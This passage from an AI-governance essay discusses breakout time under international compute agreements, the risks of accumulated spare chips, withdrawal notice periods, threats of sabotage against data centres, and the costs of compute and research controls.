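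No AI law or agreement in force by December 2026 appears to use breakout time as its standard. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Crossing that threshold gives the developer extra duties but does not ban the training run, and the threshold doesn't depend on how soon anyone could build something more dangerous. The Iran deal remains the main precedent for setting limits by breakout time.

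### Plan A's spare chips

Few governments would want to lose 98% of their chips, and Plan A lets the stock keep growing. Tom Davidson of Forethought calls this stock "dry tinder", meaning compute that rules keep out of capability research but a government could redirect if the rules failed.

On his figures, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. At the AI Futures Project's rate of a fivefold speed-up for each tenfold increase in compute, a takeoff would be 25 times as fast in 2033 and about 600 times as fast in 2040. A takeoff that would have lasted a year at the start of the deal would last two weeks in 2033 and about 14 hours in 2040. More companies and countries would also be able to attempt one.

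A reader who replied to Forethought objected that some steps take time however many chips are available. If an experiment takes a week to give a result, more chips won't produce that first result sooner. This is a good argument against a 14-hour takeoff, since a single practice attempt as long as Astra's 29-hour attack on a browser would take longer than that. But even if such delays stretched the takeoff to two months, governments that need 90 days to respond would still be too late.

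How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would be with no deal. Davidson accepts that if a takeoff would almost certainly kill everyone anyway, making it faster adds little risk. If the risk is only 10%, and a shortage of chips would have prevented a rapid takeoff, a deal that lets chips accumulate and then collapses could leave the world worse off than no deal. Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* lists a second critic who worries about the stock of spare compute.

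The AI Futures Project proposes putting chips where the rival country can destroy them. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China would build its own in Canada. The chips would also need a steady supply of encrypted messages from the other country to keep running. If one side cheated, the other would stop the messages and destroy the data centres. The locations should make a war less likely. The United States couldn't defend a site in Mongolia, but it could wreck the equipment before leaving, so China would gain nothing by seizing it. Each country would keep a smaller, protected reserve of chips, in proportion to how many it had before the deal.

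Davidson doubts that this would work. If a takeoff lasts days, inspectors would have to detect the violation and the rival would have to destroy the chips within those days. Meanwhile, the violator could copy its weights and methods elsewhere. He most doubts that the rival would carry out the threat. Suppose the United States cheats in 2040, when it has 35% of the world's compute and China has 20%. If China destroys the new data centres, each side falls back on its reserve, and China's compute drops from more than half of the United States' to a tenth of it. Both countries would also have to lose the chip factories and robot industries built during the deal, or the violator could quickly replace its chips. China would give up most of its new economy and weaken its own position in the race that might follow.

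One remedy Davidson offers is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. This would make the threat credible, but a false alarm would be disastrous. The lowest false-alarm rate in Kimpson and colleagues' simulation was three in 2,000 days at each site, which would mean about 55 false alarms a year across 100 sites. An automatic response would need far better evidence than any detector has yet produced.

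Davidson would rather begin by freezing the number of chips and letting software improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if that turned out to be safer, but would find it very hard to give up data centres they had already built. The main drawback is that progress through software is probably less safe. Developers with plenty of chips can run large models that reason in readable text, but if chips are scarce they may turn to more efficient models that reason in internal numbers nobody can read. Better software could also leak to hidden projects, although developers could favour methods that work only on large clusters or on particular chips.

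Adding chips therefore shortens an open breakout, while improving software shortens a hidden one. The AI Futures Project puts the chance of breakdown or serious decline in ten years at about 50%, and the chance of a hidden project at about 20%. These estimates favour Davidson's starting point. But the 20% estimate assumes that Plan A restrains algorithmic progress, and hidden projects would be more dangerous under Davidson's alternative.

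### When an agreement weakens or ends

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman gives the project's 50% estimate more precisely as 48% and objects that a scenario cannot test a policy if it assumes the political change that the policy depends on. If the risk of failure were the same every year, a 50% risk over ten years would mean 6.7% a year and 29% over the first five years. There is no record of AI agreements to check this against.

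Arms control agreements can decline slowly. The Atlantic Council (2026) describes New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, as a hollow shell between Russia's suspension of it in February 2023 and its expiry in February 2026. If an AI agreement declined in the same way, inspectors might lose access while the limits formally remained in force. Breakout time might be no shorter, but governments would take longer to notice a breakout.

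A notice period gives the other parties some warning when a country openly withdraws. Finke recommends four months, which is rather short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements. Finke would allow withdrawal only in extraordinary circumstances, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does. Governments may still disagree about whether a withdrawal is valid, and the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from that treaty as legitimate.

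How much time the notice period adds depends on what the departing country may do during it. In the middle case for a new base model, a country that kept to every limit throughout a four-month notice period would reach the end point about 289 days after giving notice (120 + 169). If it could hire staff, write training tasks and run small experiments during that period, it would finish its preparation early and reach the end point after 199 days. An agreement should therefore keep its research limits and inspections in force until the notice period ends. Even then, a country willing to break the rules can prepare in secret before it gives notice.

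A fixed expiry date has a similar problem. Finke warns that developers will spend the agreement's final months getting ready if they are confident that governments won't renew it. Breakout time would then be shortest just as the limits end.

### Threats of sabotage

States could also deter a breakout by threatening to sabotage it, with or without an agreement. A 2025 proposal calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would interfere with its training runs or, at the extreme, bomb its data centres. Supporters argue that sabotage is easy enough that the great powers already deter each other in this way.

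The time gained would depend on the damage. A developer that quickly noticed someone had corrupted a training run could return to a checkpoint and might lose only days. If it noticed nothing until the end, it would lose the whole main run, which takes 46 days in the middle case. Bombing a data centre could delay a project without spare capacity by the four to 12 months it takes to build another. None of this would destroy the methods or every copy of the weights.

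MIRI's researchers think a world that relies on threats of sabotage for stability carries an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. Such threats may push governments to hide their work. A rival would also have to decide which training run was a bid for dominance, and most early signs have innocent explanations. Under Plan A, the two sides would at least agree in advance on what would count as a violation and what the targets would be. An unannounced strike on a data centre inside the United States or China would risk a much larger war.

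Sabotage can lengthen breakout time while making it harder to estimate. The 2025 bombing of Iran is an imperfect but useful comparison. It must have slowed enrichment at the damaged plants, but it also left inspectors unable to account for Iran's most highly enriched uranium.

### What the controls would cost

A cap on new training would delay or prevent useful AI, but people would keep the AI they already have. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, argues that AI frozen at today's level would still transform society over 20 years about as much as the internet has. If so, a cap would sacrifice much less of AI's benefit than destroying strong models or most of the world's chips. Monitoring looks fairly cheap. The summary puts the initial hardware at a few billion dollars and the continuing cost at perhaps 0.1 to 1% of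 the cost of each new data centre.

A limit that applies to safety and capability research alike could also hold back safety work. One of Plan A's creators gives a well-run ten-year slowdown a 95% chance of leading to a great future, against 50% for a slowdown enforced only by harsh compute caps and 20% for no slowdown. These are one person's judgements about his own team's plan, but they illustrate the disadvantage of such caps.

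Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that oversight would not be intrusive, because the rules would cover specialised chips costing about $40,000 each and leave phones and laptops alone. That would be true at first, but if efficiency tripled every year, the work of 16 H100s would need only a tenth of one within five years, and ordinary computers would start to matter. Scher and colleagues give this as a reason to restrict research, since they consider monitoring home computers morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. Restricting research would intrude on scientists, however, because officials would have to question them and might watch them. The draft's defence is that superintelligence built by one company could give fewer than a dozen people unrivalled power, which would be worse.

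The controls could also speed up progress once they end. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* reports its creators' view that a complete pause would almost certainly collapse within years or decades, and that the race might then resume in worse conditions. How fast it resumed would depend on how many chips and untried methods had accumulated. A freeze on chip production would leave the fewest chips to redirect, and a ban on research the fewest untried methods. Finke would raise a training limit in steps instead of lifting it all at once, which would let governments test the models from one step before permitting the next.
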